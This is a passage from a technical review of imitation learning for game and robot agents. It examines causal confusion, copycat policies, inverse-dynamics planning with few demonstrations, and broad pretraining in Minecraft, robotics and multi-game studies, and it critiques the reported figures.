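The choice of radius matters much more than the choice of rule. For Inner-Outer, the mean score was 0.30 with radii of 100 and 200 (in the game's units of distance) and 0.85 with radii of 800 and 3,200. With small radii, a slight error stops the window from advancing. For the Radius rule, increasing r from 800 to 1,600 raised the score on Benchmark 0 from 0.28 to 0.48. Lengthening both context windows raised FI on that route by no more than this, so a comparison of context lengths is fair only if every version gets the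 same choice of radii. The paper labels the radius scores as AUC, but they may be FI, because the values for the three Benchmark routes at r = 1,600 are identical to the full model's FI. If so, part of the gain is automatic, since a larger radius lets the agent stray further before its FI drops.

### Causal confusion

A longer past can make an imitation policy worse even when there is no recorded future to conflict with it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain why with the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of the road and the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very accurately from the light, and is wrong only when the driver starts to brake. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only after it has braked, so a network that relies on the light never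 brakes. If the images don't include the dashboard, the network has to learn to brake from the sight of a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

In the recordings, the light and the driver's next action are correlated because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The driver was already braking for a pedestrian, which turned on the light, and the pedestrian is still there. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, and the connection with the pedestrian disappears. A reliable policy should depend only on what causes the expert's actions. Recordings alone generally can't show whether the light is a cause, but we could test this by switching it on by hand and seeing that the driver does not brake.

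Information about the past can have the same effect as the light. De Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen in Atari games. In *Pong*, the number made the network better at predicting held-out expert actions but worse at playing. They also reproduce results from an earlier experiment in a driving simulation based on *GTA V*, which compared a policy that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving more accurately, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better), but it drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions. WHAM-GPT similarly predicts well but controls poorly.

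To fix this, they train a single network that works with any subset of the input features, then find the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert about a few selected situations. This takes far fewer expert labels than DAgger because the labels are needed only to identify which features matter.

### Copycat policies

The most common false cue is the expert's previous action, according to Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. If the recording lasts 300 steps and the light changes halfway through, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong at only one step, so its error rate ε is 1/300. In the live test, the same policy starts with the brake on and never releases it, so it fails on all 150 steps where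 it should be driving. With T = 300, the bound εT² is 300 steps, which allows a failure this large even though ε is small.

This shortcut is available when the expert's actions rarely change and the policy can infer the previous action from its input. Two consecutive images are often enough to work out that action, because the difference between them shows how the car or robot moved.

To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a policy copies, its own runs should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six simulated robot tasks. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about one-eighth as large on the policy's runs as on the expert's. A walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some of the simulated running robots never started to move.

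Copying reduced the benefit of history, but adding the previous observation still improved the reward in five of the six tasks. The researchers had removed velocities from the observations, so a policy with only the current observation lacked information it needed. To reduce copying, they trained the encoder to discard information about the previous action that doesn't also help predict the next one. This raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296 but brought no significant improvement in experiments with images.

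*Bleeding Edge* meets both conditions, since players often hold a stick in one position for many steps and the agent receives its previous actions directly. Yet a longer past did no clear harm on Sky Garden. The future window may have helped prevent harm, because a frame from around the corner shows that a turn is coming and makes repeating the last action a less useful shortcut. The BC agent has no such frame, so it is more likely to copy its previous actions. Bignell and colleagues did not compare BC agents with short and long pasts, so part of BC's low mean FI of 0.45 could come from copying rather than from not knowing the route.

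### Long histories in recent robots and game agents

The problem persists in recent work, but its form depends on the type of policy. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar prediction test to policies with 16 steps of history. When policies output a single action by regression, their actions were easier to predict from their previous ones than the human demonstrators' actions were, which is the copycat pattern. The actions of diffusion policies instead depended on previous ones far less than the demonstrators' did, and these policies still performed worse when they received the history. Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policies to predict their past actions along with future ones, which forces them to retain information about the past. Wen and colleagues' remedy removes this kind of information,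 so a fix for one type of policy could make the other worse.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. A policy given only the current images succeeded 14.4% of the time on average, and one given a series of past images succeeded 12.8% of the time. History helped in two tasks and hurt in the other two. When the task was to put marshmallows in a bowl, the policy with history sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration.

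The researchers attribute the problem to expert demonstrations covering only a tiny fraction of possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. In a simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had pressed. When they also trained the network to output this number, it became more accurate on new expert runs, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to count in a way that worked only for expert histories. This is strong evidence that distribution shift was the main obstacle, because the extra training rewarded the network for extracting exactly the information it needed.

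Predicting 50 actions at a time instead of 10 reduced the problem, producing features that held up better on the robot's own runs. More demonstrations also helped, and in one task the policy with the full history eventually matched the researchers' own method. That method uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to pick out a few important moments, such as when a drawer opens. The policy receives only those frames and the current one, so a failed grasp no longer creates an unfamiliar history. Average success with this method rose to 53.6%, compared with 31.8% for past-token prediction.

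Pretraining can also affect whether past frames hurt a policy. In a simulated robot task, *ContextVLA* (Jang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that using eight frames instead of one reduced the success rate of an ordinary diffusion policy, but not that of two robot models built on pretrained vision-language models. Changing the models' starting weights showed that the vision-language pretraining made the difference. The researchers then compressed the past frames into a single vector, which also made the model faster. On a real-world task that required moving an object twice, success rose from 25% with one frame to 65%.

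Games show the same problem on a larger scale. In the *Game-TARS* data, more than 90% of actions repeat the previous one. With the standard loss, the agent predicted 59% of all actions correctly but only 12% of the non-repeated ones. Wang and colleagues then halved an action's weight in the loss each time it repeated. Overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy on non-repeated actions rose to 39%, and the success rate in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%. Measuring WHAM-GPT's accuracy separately on non-repeated actions would show whether its low training loss came mainly from repeated ones.

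Larger models and datasets also seem to help. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of play from over 40 games. Larger models, and models trained for longer, relied less on false cues. In a small test with an obstacle and a brake light, a linear model could represent a policy that solved the task but never learned it in training, while deeper networks did. Reliance on false cues therefore depends on how training works as well as on the data. Yue and colleagues also kept previous actions as an input, because without them the agent acted almost continuously, whereas human players often pause or hold a direction for several seconds.

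Robots can now use much longer histories if they don't have to process every past frame. The system in *MEM* (2026) combines several seconds of video with written notes covering up to 15 minutes of events. But lengthening the window alone is still unreliable. *Workspace Models* (2026) lists causal confusion and copying among the risks of long histories, and *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (November 2026) notes that a longer window doesn't guarantee better performance.

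Copying may not be the whole explanation. *MOON* (2026) studies agents that navigate by written directions and shows that their stored images become harmful after they leave the route. Replacing those images with copies of the current frame or with noise left most of the harm in place, so it can't have depended mainly on what the images showed. The paper's method leaves the policy unchanged and clears its history when an alarm indicates a deviation. A similar test in *Bleeding Edge* would clear the agent's past when it leaves the recorded path but keep the future window. If the agent then returned to the path more often, its history would be part of what keeps it from recovering.

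## Experiments with few demonstrations

Schäfer and colleagues trained BC and PIDM agents on increasing numbers of human runs of the same task to measure how much a predicted future can reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

### Four navigation tasks

In the two-dimensional tasks, the agent is a small box that moves around a walled map and has to reach between four and ten goals in a fixed order. It receives its own position, the positions of the goals and a record of which goals it has reached. It receives no images, so better image features can't explain a difference between agents. At each step the agent chooses a horizontal and a vertical movement, and the environment adds random noise. If the agent misses a goal, later goals don't count until it goes back.

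A person played each task 50 times with a gamepad, trying to reach all the goals as fast as possible. The researchers trained agents on 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of these runs, with 20 random seeds for each number. They scored each agent by the share of goals it reached in the right order. The table shows the ratio of the number of runs BC needed to the number PIDM needed to reach a given percentage of the highest achievable score.

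| Percentage of the highest score | Four room | Zigzag | Maze | Multiroom | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 4 | 1.33 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

BC needed about three times as many runs as PIDM on average, and five times as many at most. These ratios are coarse because there were only eight dataset sizes. For example, if BC first reached the threshold with ten runs and PIDM with two, the ratio would be 5, but six runs might have been enough for BC, which would make the ratio 3.

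With enough data, BC caught up. Its best scores in the four tasks were between 0.95 and 0.99, and PIDM's were 0.98 or 0.99.

Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain PIDM's lead. Schäfer and colleagues chose the network that worked best for BC and used it for both methods. They also adjusted BC's learning rate for each task but kept PIDM's the same. However, they chose the network in tests with 50 runs, and a smaller network might have suited BC better with only two or five runs.

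### Looking up the next state

The state predictor in these tasks finds the state in the training runs that is nearest to the agent's own and returns the state that followed it. It uses straight-line distance and searches only states in which the player was heading for the same goal.

Suppose the agent is at (10, 5), and the nearest recorded position is (10.2, 5.5), from which the player moved to (11, 5.5). The IDM receives (10, 5) as the current position and (11, 5.5) as the next one. If the IDM has learned how actions change position, it moves the agent right and slightly up, which also brings the agent closer to the recorded path.

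This search is built to treat nearby positions as similar and to always distinguish a run towards the second goal from a run towards the third. BC receives the same information but has to learn from the recordings how to use it. Testing an agent that copies the player's action from the nearest recorded state would show how much of the reduction in demonstrations comes from the search. Schäfer and colleagues compared only BC and PIDM, so the search's contribution remains unknown.

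They looked only one step ahead because the effects of random noise build up over time, making predictions further ahead less accurate. Among horizons of up to 50 steps, one step had the lowest error in all four tasks.

### Where the IDM uses the future

According to the variance theorem, a known future helps most where different futures correspond to different actions. To find these places, Schäfer and colleagues grouped similar states into 500 clusters and estimated, for each cluster, how much the player's action varied with the next state. The variation was greatest around the goals. Some of this variation may come from the grouping, because players turn sharply at a goal and one cluster can include positions where they were heading different ways.

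The researchers then tested whether the trained IDM used the future in the same places. For each of 50 or 75 representative states per task, they gave the IDM eight possible next states, in the four main directions and the four diagonals. Near the goals, the IDM's actions pointed towards whichever next state it received. Elsewhere, its actions pointed in much the same direction for all eight next states, so it behaved like a BC policy.

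This pattern fits the theorem, and it could affect the score a lot, since one missed goal blocks all the later ones. It also counts against the idea that PIDM does better mainly because the lookup guides a drifting agent back to the recorded path. An IDM that ignores the next state in a corridor can't steer towards it there. But these IDMs had trained on all 50 human runs, and with that much data BC performed almost as well as PIDM. An IDM trained on two or five runs may use the future state differently.

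### Human runs and planner runs

To replace the human player with a planner, Schäfer and colleagues collected 50 runs of each task with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. It replanned its path to the next goal at every step, which let it correct for the noise. Its runs were about as long as the human ones (an average of 263 steps in Multiroom, compared with 259) but varied less. The lookup could therefore usually find a closer match, and its predictions on held-out runs were more accurate, especially when it had few runs to search.

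PIDM generally needed far fewer planner runs than human runs. To reach 90% of the highest score, it needed a fifth as many in Four room and Multiroom, a tenth as many in Zigzag and two-fifths as many in Maze. The one exception was reaching 95% in Maze, which took twice as many planner runs as human runs.

Across the tasks and both kinds of data, agents with more accurate state predictions reached more goals, but this doesn't prove that the accuracy was the cause. Adding runs improves the predictor but also gives the IDM more training data, and the planner's consistent actions may be easier to learn than a person's. A stronger test would change only the predictor, as Zhao and colleagues did when they gave the same IDM recorded and generated frames.

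In Multiroom, the only task tested, BC did worse with planner runs. It also trained less stably, even after a new search for a good learning rate.

### The Tour task

The game experiment used the Tour, the 36-second route through the Dojo that ends at the gong. Schäfer and colleagues used datasets of 5, 15, 20, 25 and 30 human runs. For each dataset size, they trained five agents of each type, and each agent made ten attempts. Two people who knew the task watched the attempts without knowing which type of agent was playing, and checked which of eleven milestones it reached.

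PIDM reached 87% of the milestones with 15 runs. BC needed 25 runs to reach 81%, and with 15 it reached only about 60%, according to Microsoft's blog post. These percentages are averages over milestones, so they don't show how often an agent completed the whole route. An agent that always missed only the last milestone would score 91%.

The paper's claim that BC needs 66% more data comes from dividing 25 by 15. Because there were no tests between 5 and 15 runs, PIDM might have passed 80% with as few as six, and BC might have needed only 21. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to about 4.2. Microsoft's project page mentions agents that imitate complex gameplay from as few as 10 demonstrations, but the Tour experiment did not include a test with 10.

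The Tour tests how well the agents learn a known behaviour, because the state predictor takes its future frame from a training run of the same route. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that frame, since PIDM also trained on several horizons and received an indication of elapsed time.

Elapsed time could help at the end of the route, where the last milestone is to stay still after striking the gong. BC has only one second of history, and the view of the gong may look similar before and after the strike. The PIDM agent instead receives a frame recorded at about the right moment, when the player was already standing still. Giving BC the elapsed time as an input would show how much it matters.

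The lookup can also be mistimed. The human runs differ in length by up to 4.5 seconds, and an agent half a second behind the chosen run receives a frame half a second too far ahead. PIDM still reached 95% of the milestones with 30 runs, so the mistiming can't have done much harm. The IDM was trained with futures up to 26 steps ahead, or almost a second, which may have made it less sensitive to such gaps.

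PIDM had no advantage in another task in the game. Schäfer and colleagues used this task, which was more complex and had more milestones, to choose the settings for both methods. With 30 runs, BC reached 88% and PIDM 86%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirty runs may have been enough for BC to catch up, as in the two-dimensional tasks. Bignell and colleagues likewise found no benefit from future frames after training on 30 runs of Dojo Ramp.

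### Sixteen games with few action labels

In Schäfer and colleagues' experiments, both methods learned from the same recordings. In tests on Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games, Morin and colleagues instead trained BC only on the labelled examples and gave IDM labelling an extra 2.6 million transitions (pairs of consecutive frames) without actions. IDM labelling fills in the missing actions for a policy to imitate.

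In nine games, IDM labelling outperformed BC by what the researchers describe as a few orders of magnitude. The scores are normalized, so this presumably refers to the number of labels needed to reach the same score. A reduction of two orders of magnitude would mean needing 1,000 labelled transitions instead of 100,000. In the other seven games, the gain was modest or absent.

The researchers also divided the games by how the character moves. In nine of them, including Maze, Miner and Starpilot, it moves only when the player presses a button. In the other seven, momentum, gravity or moving platforms can also move it. The average gain was larger in the first group, but that doesn't show that these are the same nine games that had the very large gains.

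The difference between the groups makes sense. A character in mid-air falls whatever the player presses, so two frames may not reveal the action. Momentum causes a similar problem. If the character moves to the right between two frames, the player may be pushing right or have just let go. An earlier frame would show how fast the character was already moving, but Morin and colleagues gave the IDM only two frames to keep the comparison with BC simple. Some of the IDM's weakness in these games may come from that choice.

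BC did worse in Procgen partly because of its method and partly because it had no access to the unlabelled transitions. Comparing two other algorithms, LAPO and LAPO+, comes closer to isolating the benefit of a second frame.

LAPO, an existing algorithm, first learns from unlabelled transitions a code for what changed between two frames. A policy then learns to predict this code from the first frame alone, and a small network trained on the labelled examples translates the policy's prediction into a button press. In LAPO+, Morin and colleagues' own version, the small network instead translates the code computed from both frames, and the resulting actions serve as labels for training the policy.

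LAPO+ consistently did better than the other algorithm, even though both had the same transitions, labels and total training steps. This supports the claim that an action is easier to learn from two frames than from one. With few labels, both algorithms often did much better than BC and ordinary IDM labelling, but with many labels they tended to do worse.

### Push-T and LIBERO-10

Morin and colleagues tested BC on fairer terms in two robot benchmarks. In Push-T, a disc pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. LIBERO-10 consists of ten long tasks from LIBERO. The agents had action labels for ten demonstrations in Push-T and for two per task in LIBERO-10, about 5% of the recordings. Every model, including BC, started from a network trained on all the recordings to predict future frames.

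The methods with an IDM still outperformed BC in most settings. The gap was especially large in Push-T, where the action is a position for the disc, so a later frame nearly reveals the action. Pretraining on video didn't remove the IDM's advantage, at least where inverse dynamics was very simple.

The researchers also trained a single network to choose actions directly, predict future frames and infer actions from pairs of states, among other tasks. They could then compare two ways of acting with the same trained weights. Predicting a future and inferring the action from it worked at least as well as choosing the action directly.

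The LIBERO-10 evidence is less reliable than the Push-T evidence because each method had only three training runs, and results varied considerably between them when the models generated actions by diffusion. A simpler linear output did better overall.

### Planning with compressed images

*Latent Diffusion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Xie, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) compares a PIDM with a BC policy that can represent several possible actions. The PIDM, called LDP, compresses each image into a vector. A diffusion model predicts a series of future vectors, and an IDM computes the action between each consecutive pair. The BC policy, Diffusion Policy, uses a similar network to generate a series of actions directly.

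The table gives success rates in four simulated robot tasks when neither method had extra data. The number of demonstrations is in brackets.

| Method | Lift (3) | Can (100) | Square (100) | Cube transfer (25) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| LDP | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The paper reports a mean of 0.65 for LDP, but its scores on the four tasks average 0.62. Most of the gain comes from the cube task, in which one robot arm passes a block to another. LDP had no advantage in Square, and the differences in Lift and Can are small enough to be chance, given only two training runs per method and 50 attempts for each success rate.

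The two methods also train their encoders differently. LDP trains its encoder to reconstruct images before training the rest of the system, while Diffusion Policy trains its encoder together with the policy. This difference is unlikely to explain the result. When Xie and colleagues gave Diffusion Policy an encoder trained by reconstruction, the policy's mean success rate was 0.49, even though the encoder had also learned from extra data.

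After training on 82 demonstrations, LDP succeeded 73.3% of the time at picking up a block with a real robot, and Diffusion Policy succeeded 69.6% of the time. The difference is smaller than LDP's reported uncertainty of 7 percentage points.

As in Schäfer and colleagues' experiments, looking a short distance ahead worked best. When LDP predicted states four steps apart and the IDM filled in four actions at a time, the average success rate in Lift, Can and Square fell from 0.62 to 0.49.

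LDP's most impressive score, a mean of 0.95, required extra data. Xie and colleagues added demonstrations without actions, which helped train the planner, and 500 failed attempts by a poorly trained BC agent, which helped train the IDM. The mean was 0.66 with only the extra demonstrations and 0.70 with only the failed attempts, so the two kinds of data were much more useful together.

None of the Diffusion Policy baselines learned actions from both kinds of data, so the score of 0.95 doesn't measure LDP's advantage over BC with equal data. When failed attempts are the only extra data, the closest comparison is a Diffusion Policy trained first on them and then on the demonstrations. It averaged 0.64 to LDP's 0.70, but it scored higher than LDP on the cube task, 0.78 to 0.71.

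### A known behaviour from less data

In all of these experiments, the agents trained on recordings of the task they later had to perform. They still had to deal with some variation, such as random movement in the navigation tasks, network delays in the game and different starting positions of the block on the real robot. The results therefore measure how many demonstrations an agent needs to learn a known behaviour well enough to cope with such changes, not whether it can follow a new one.

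Schäfer and colleagues' predictors can't supply a new route by themselves, so an agent in the Dojo would keep receiving frames from the Tour even if someone wanted it to go elsewhere. Replacing the training run in the lookup with a recording of another route, without retraining the IDM, would test whether the agent can follow a new trajectory. The agent might still take the Tour route, because all its training runs followed that route.

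## Studies of pretraining on broad datasets

Broad pretraining could let an agent perform a new behaviour immediately, or it could reduce the number of demonstrations the agent needs to learn it. Studies of games and robots offer much more evidence for the second benefit.

### Minecraft from online videos

Early studies trained a separate agent for each game on very little data. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, applied behavioural cloning to twelve games. For each modern game, two people supplied half an hour of play apiece. The agents learned the basic rules but could not match human players.

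Larger datasets of this kind are expensive because someone has to record the keyboard or controller along with the screen. Online videos of games are plentiful, but most don't show what the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used an IDM to fill in the missing actions in videos of *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Hired players recorded 1,962 hours of play with their key presses and mouse movements. From these recordings, the IDM learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on held-out recordings and needed about a hundredth as much data as a BC model trained on the same recordings.

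The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of *Minecraft* videos and kept about 70,000, leaving out clips from other game modes or with overlays such as the player's face. They used the IDM to label these videos with actions, then trained a BC policy with half a billion parameters on them. Like any BC policy, it received no future frames when it played, and it had no input for specifying a task.

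During an hour in a new world, the policy chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and occasionally built a crafting table, which a skilled player can do in about 50 seconds. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the hired players averaged 5.44. It never made tools.

Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy with BC on two narrower datasets. One contained online videos whose descriptions suggested that the player was just starting a new world. The other came from hired players who had ten minutes to build a simple house. The table shows how often the fine-tuned agents produced each item, as a multiple of how often the agent without fine-tuning did.

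| | Fine-tuned on early-game videos | Fine-tuned on house building |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 | 7 |
| Planks | 6.1 | 59 |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 | 213 |
| All crafted items | 5.5 | 59 |
| New skills | None | Making wooden and stone tools |

The early-game videos were a subset of the pretraining data, so fine-tuning on them changed the mixture of examples without giving the policy new information about the game. Forests appear both in videos of beginners who need wood and in videos of established players who are passing through. The pretrained policy imitates both groups, and fine-tuning presumably makes it imitate the beginners more often.

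The large ratios for house building are a poor measure of how much better the agent played. Multiplying 0.19 by 213 gives about 40 crafting tables an hour, far more than the hired players made or any player would need. But making wooden and stone tools is a real advance, because it takes a long series of steps that the agent had never completed before.

The agent's play without fine-tuning is a poor measure of what it gained from pretraining. That play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, while the results after fine-tuning on house building kept improving. The amount of data mattered too. Without fine-tuning, agents built crafting tables only if they had trained on more than 5,000 hours of play. After fine-tuning, only the agent pretrained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That agent also had a much larger network than the others in this comparison, so the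 extra data may not be the only reason.

### Robot policies trained on hundreds of tasks

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tests whether broad pretraining also helps robots. A large behaviour model (LBM) is a policy trained on demonstrations of many robot tasks. The team's LBM receives camera images, the positions of the robot's two grippers and a written instruction, and generates a short sequence of movements by diffusion. The team trained it on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The Toyota Research Institute, where the study was run, had collected 545 of these hours, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from public datasets.

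For each test task, the team compared the LBM with a policy of the same design trained only on that task. Both started with an image encoder pretrained on pictures and text, so a difference in their performance reflects the LBM's additional robot demonstrations rather than general visual features.

The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 attempts per policy for each task and condition. The operator did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and tested every policy in random order on one starting arrangement before moving on to the next. To restore the arrangement between trials, the operator laid a picture of it over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Without such precautions, a change in the lighting or a slightly easier starting position could favour one policy.

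Without fine-tuning, the LBM had some success under normal conditions on every task from its training data, so one network can learn many tasks at once. But it was no better overall than the single-task policies. In simulation, the difference across all tasks was not statistically significant. On real robots, the LBM did worse in three of eight comparisons and about the same in the other five.

Fine-tuning on the target task changed the result. The next table gives the number of comparisons in which the fine-tuned LBM had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy. The changed conditions were different lighting, textures or camera positions in simulation, and different objects or another robot station in the real world.

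| Tasks | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and short, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and long, real | 2 of 5 | Not tested |

The single-task policy was significantly better in only two of these comparisons, both on simulated tasks from the pretraining data. The results in the top row suggest that pretraining is most useful when the surroundings differ from those in the task's own demonstrations. The long tasks, which included coring and slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, were so hard that both policies had low success rates, which left little room for a difference. When the team counted completed steps instead of complete successes, the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better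 on four of the five long tasks in each of the three settings.

Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, an LBM fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed more of the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them. In the long simulated tasks, the LBM needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the single-task policies. The TRI team estimates that pretraining reduces the demonstrations needed by a factor of three to five overall. This counts only demonstrations of the new task, so someone who first has to collect the pretraining data saves no effort if they have only one task.

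More pretraining data led to better results after fine-tuning. The team pretrained models on a quarter, half and all of the institute's tasks, and on all of them plus the public data. Each increase in pretraining data produced a significant improvement when the models were fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations of the new task, but the amount of pretraining data mattered less when they were fine-tuned on all the demonstrations.

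The comparison's statistical tests cover variation between attempts but not between training runs, so retraining the models could change some results. A programming error also scaled some pretraining data incorrectly. Correcting it in a smaller simulation test made little difference under normal conditions but improved performance under changed ones, so the published results may slightly understate the LBM's advantage.

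These studies also provide little evidence about new behaviours without fine-tuning. The team did not expect the LBM to succeed at the new tasks before fine-tuning. At that stage, the team tested it on them only in simulation, where they measured partial progress.

The variety of the data seems to matter as well as the amount. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys robot policies built on networks already trained on images and text. One early policy, RT-1, benefited more from varied data than from additional data of the same kind. Demonstrations from other robots and places were important for getting a later policy, π0.5, to work in homes it had not trained in, while images and text from the web mainly helped it with unfamiliar objects. Lin, Arora and colleagues write in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, a later study from the Toyota Research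 Institute, that coverage remains a problem for LBMs too.

### One model for many games

Researchers can now pretrain a single BC policy on hundreds of games. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos in which players display a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A network read the buttons and stick positions from this picture, with 96% accuracy for the buttons. The researchers then covered the picture so that the policy couldn't read the actions from it. They also removed stretches in which the player did little, because the policy otherwise learned to stay idle too often. This left 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games.

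Without fine-tuning, the policy completed some tasks, including fights, jumping puzzles and journeys to a given place, in a range of games. Some of the games have fixed levels, which the policy may have seen in training, while others generate a new level for each run. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two groups, so the policy does not depend entirely on memorised levels. However, with only five attempts per task, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison also tests new levels in familiar kinds of games, a much smaller change than a new game.

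To test whether pretraining helps on new games, the researchers left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the policy on it, and compared the result with an identical network trained only on that game. They did this for two games. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in a game viewed from above at an angle and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. The second gain may be larger because action role-playing games make up about a third of the pretraining data.

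These percentages are relative. If the network trained from scratch completes 40% of its tasks, a gain of 25% means the pretrained network completes 50%, not 65%. After fine-tuning on 30 hours of play from the 3D game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks involving mechanics specific to that game. Pretraining helped most with skills that many games share. Even this smaller dataset was far larger than the thirty runs of a single route in *Bleeding Edge*.

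The comparison measures how much pretraining helps after fine-tuning, not how well the policy plays a new game before fine-tuning. The abstract of the January version describes the transfer to unseen games without specifying that the policy was fine-tuned, but Magne and colleagues added the words "when fine-tuned" in the version for a 2026 computer vision conference.

In another multi-game project, Yue and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding videos. They trained an IDM on their recordings of human play and used it to label a collection of online videos about ten times as large. They then compared a policy trained first on these videos and then on the recorded play with a policy of the same size trained only on the recorded play.

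The first policy predicted held-out human actions much better, but people who watched both policies play did not significantly prefer it. In a simple racing game, both took about 38 seconds per lap. In a simple shooting game, the policy with the extra videos scored 24 and the other 26.5, a small difference compared with the variation between attempts. Yue and colleagues suspect that videos of other games taught the policy movements that look out of place in the test games.

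Every test game was also in the recorded play, which may be why the videos added so little. The TRI team likewise found that the amount of pretraining mattered less when there were many demonstrations of the target task. The *Minecraft* agent, by contrast, had a large collection of videos and much less recorded play. Broad pretraining therefore seems most valuable when the target data lack something important, such as common skills or different surroundings.

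The result is also a reason for caution in judging pretraining by prediction error. In *Minecraft*, prediction error was misleading in the opposite direction. After seven passes through the videos, the policy became worse at predicting the hired players' actions, but it played no worse, and its results after fine-tuning kept improving.

### Copying everyone or copying someone

A dataset from many people contains many ways of playing. For *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2024) recorded matches of the shooting game *Doom II* between ten people, all on the same map, and studied the six who had played the most. Some stayed near the outer edge of the map, while others ran straight for the centre. The strongest player averaged 20 kills and won 62% of matches, and the weakest averaged five kills and won none.

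The researchers trained separate models on individual players' recordings, and the resulting agents behaved aggressively or passively, like the players they learned from. Overall, the agents performed about as well as the average player in the dataset.

If one BC policy learns from all the players, it learns a weighted average of what they do. Let k stand for the player. Then

p(a | s) = Σ p(k | s) · p(a | s, k).

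Here p(a | s, k) is the probability that player k takes action a in situation s, and p(k | s) is player k's share of the recordings of that situation. More data makes the estimate of this average more accurate but doesn't turn it into any one player's behaviour.

Suppose that Anna heads for the centre nine times out of ten and Ben once in ten, and that they contribute the same number of recordings. A policy trained on all the recordings heads for the centre half the time. If it makes this choice twice and has no record of the first, its two choices differ in 50% of cases, compared with 18% for each player. The policy matches the players' combined frequencies, but it is less consistent than either of them.

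A longer memory can make the policy more consistent. If the policy went to the centre the first time, the recordings that match its past are nine times as likely to be Anna's as Ben's, so the probability that it chooses the centre again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It tends to keep to one style, but its random first choice determines which, and a user still cannot ask it to play like Ben.

Training a separate model for each player solves this problem but leaves each model with little data. The *Doom* recordings total a little over four hours, so the six players contributed an average of at most about 45 minutes each. Pretraining on everyone and then fine-tuning on one player would let the model learn the map and the controls from all the recordings. Adding the player's name as an input would have a similar effect with a single model. In both cases, the policy could copy Anna only to the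 extent that her recordings show what she would do, and it would have to extrapolate in situations that only Ben encountered.

Fine-tuning selects a style only if the examples share that style. Jelley and colleagues fine-tuned their *Bleeding Edge* agent on runs that led equally often to three jumppads, so they needed a reward to make it prefer one. Behavior cloning on only the runs to the left jumppad would also have trained the agent to go there. Either way, the agent ends up with one fixed preference, and changing it requires more training.

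Giving a policy instructions as input avoids this retraining. Yue and colleagues tested their policies in a *Quake* maze where the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without an instruction, the policies often missed a button, because walking past one differs only slightly from what human players do. With the instruction "press the red button", models of all four sizes succeeded more often. But the policies could follow only simple instructions similar to those in their training data.

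The signal can also describe how well someone plays. Kadam and Parsa report that some recent robot models learn from both failed and good attempts by receiving a label for the quality of each attempt or action. At run time, the operator can ask for good actions. Without such labels, a BC policy would copy the failures in proportion to their number.

### High scores from memorised tasks

A pretrained policy can do very well on a benchmark and still fail in a new situation. Kadam and Parsa report that a better fine-tuning method raised one model's average success rate on the LIBERO benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1%. They also review evidence that some robot models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

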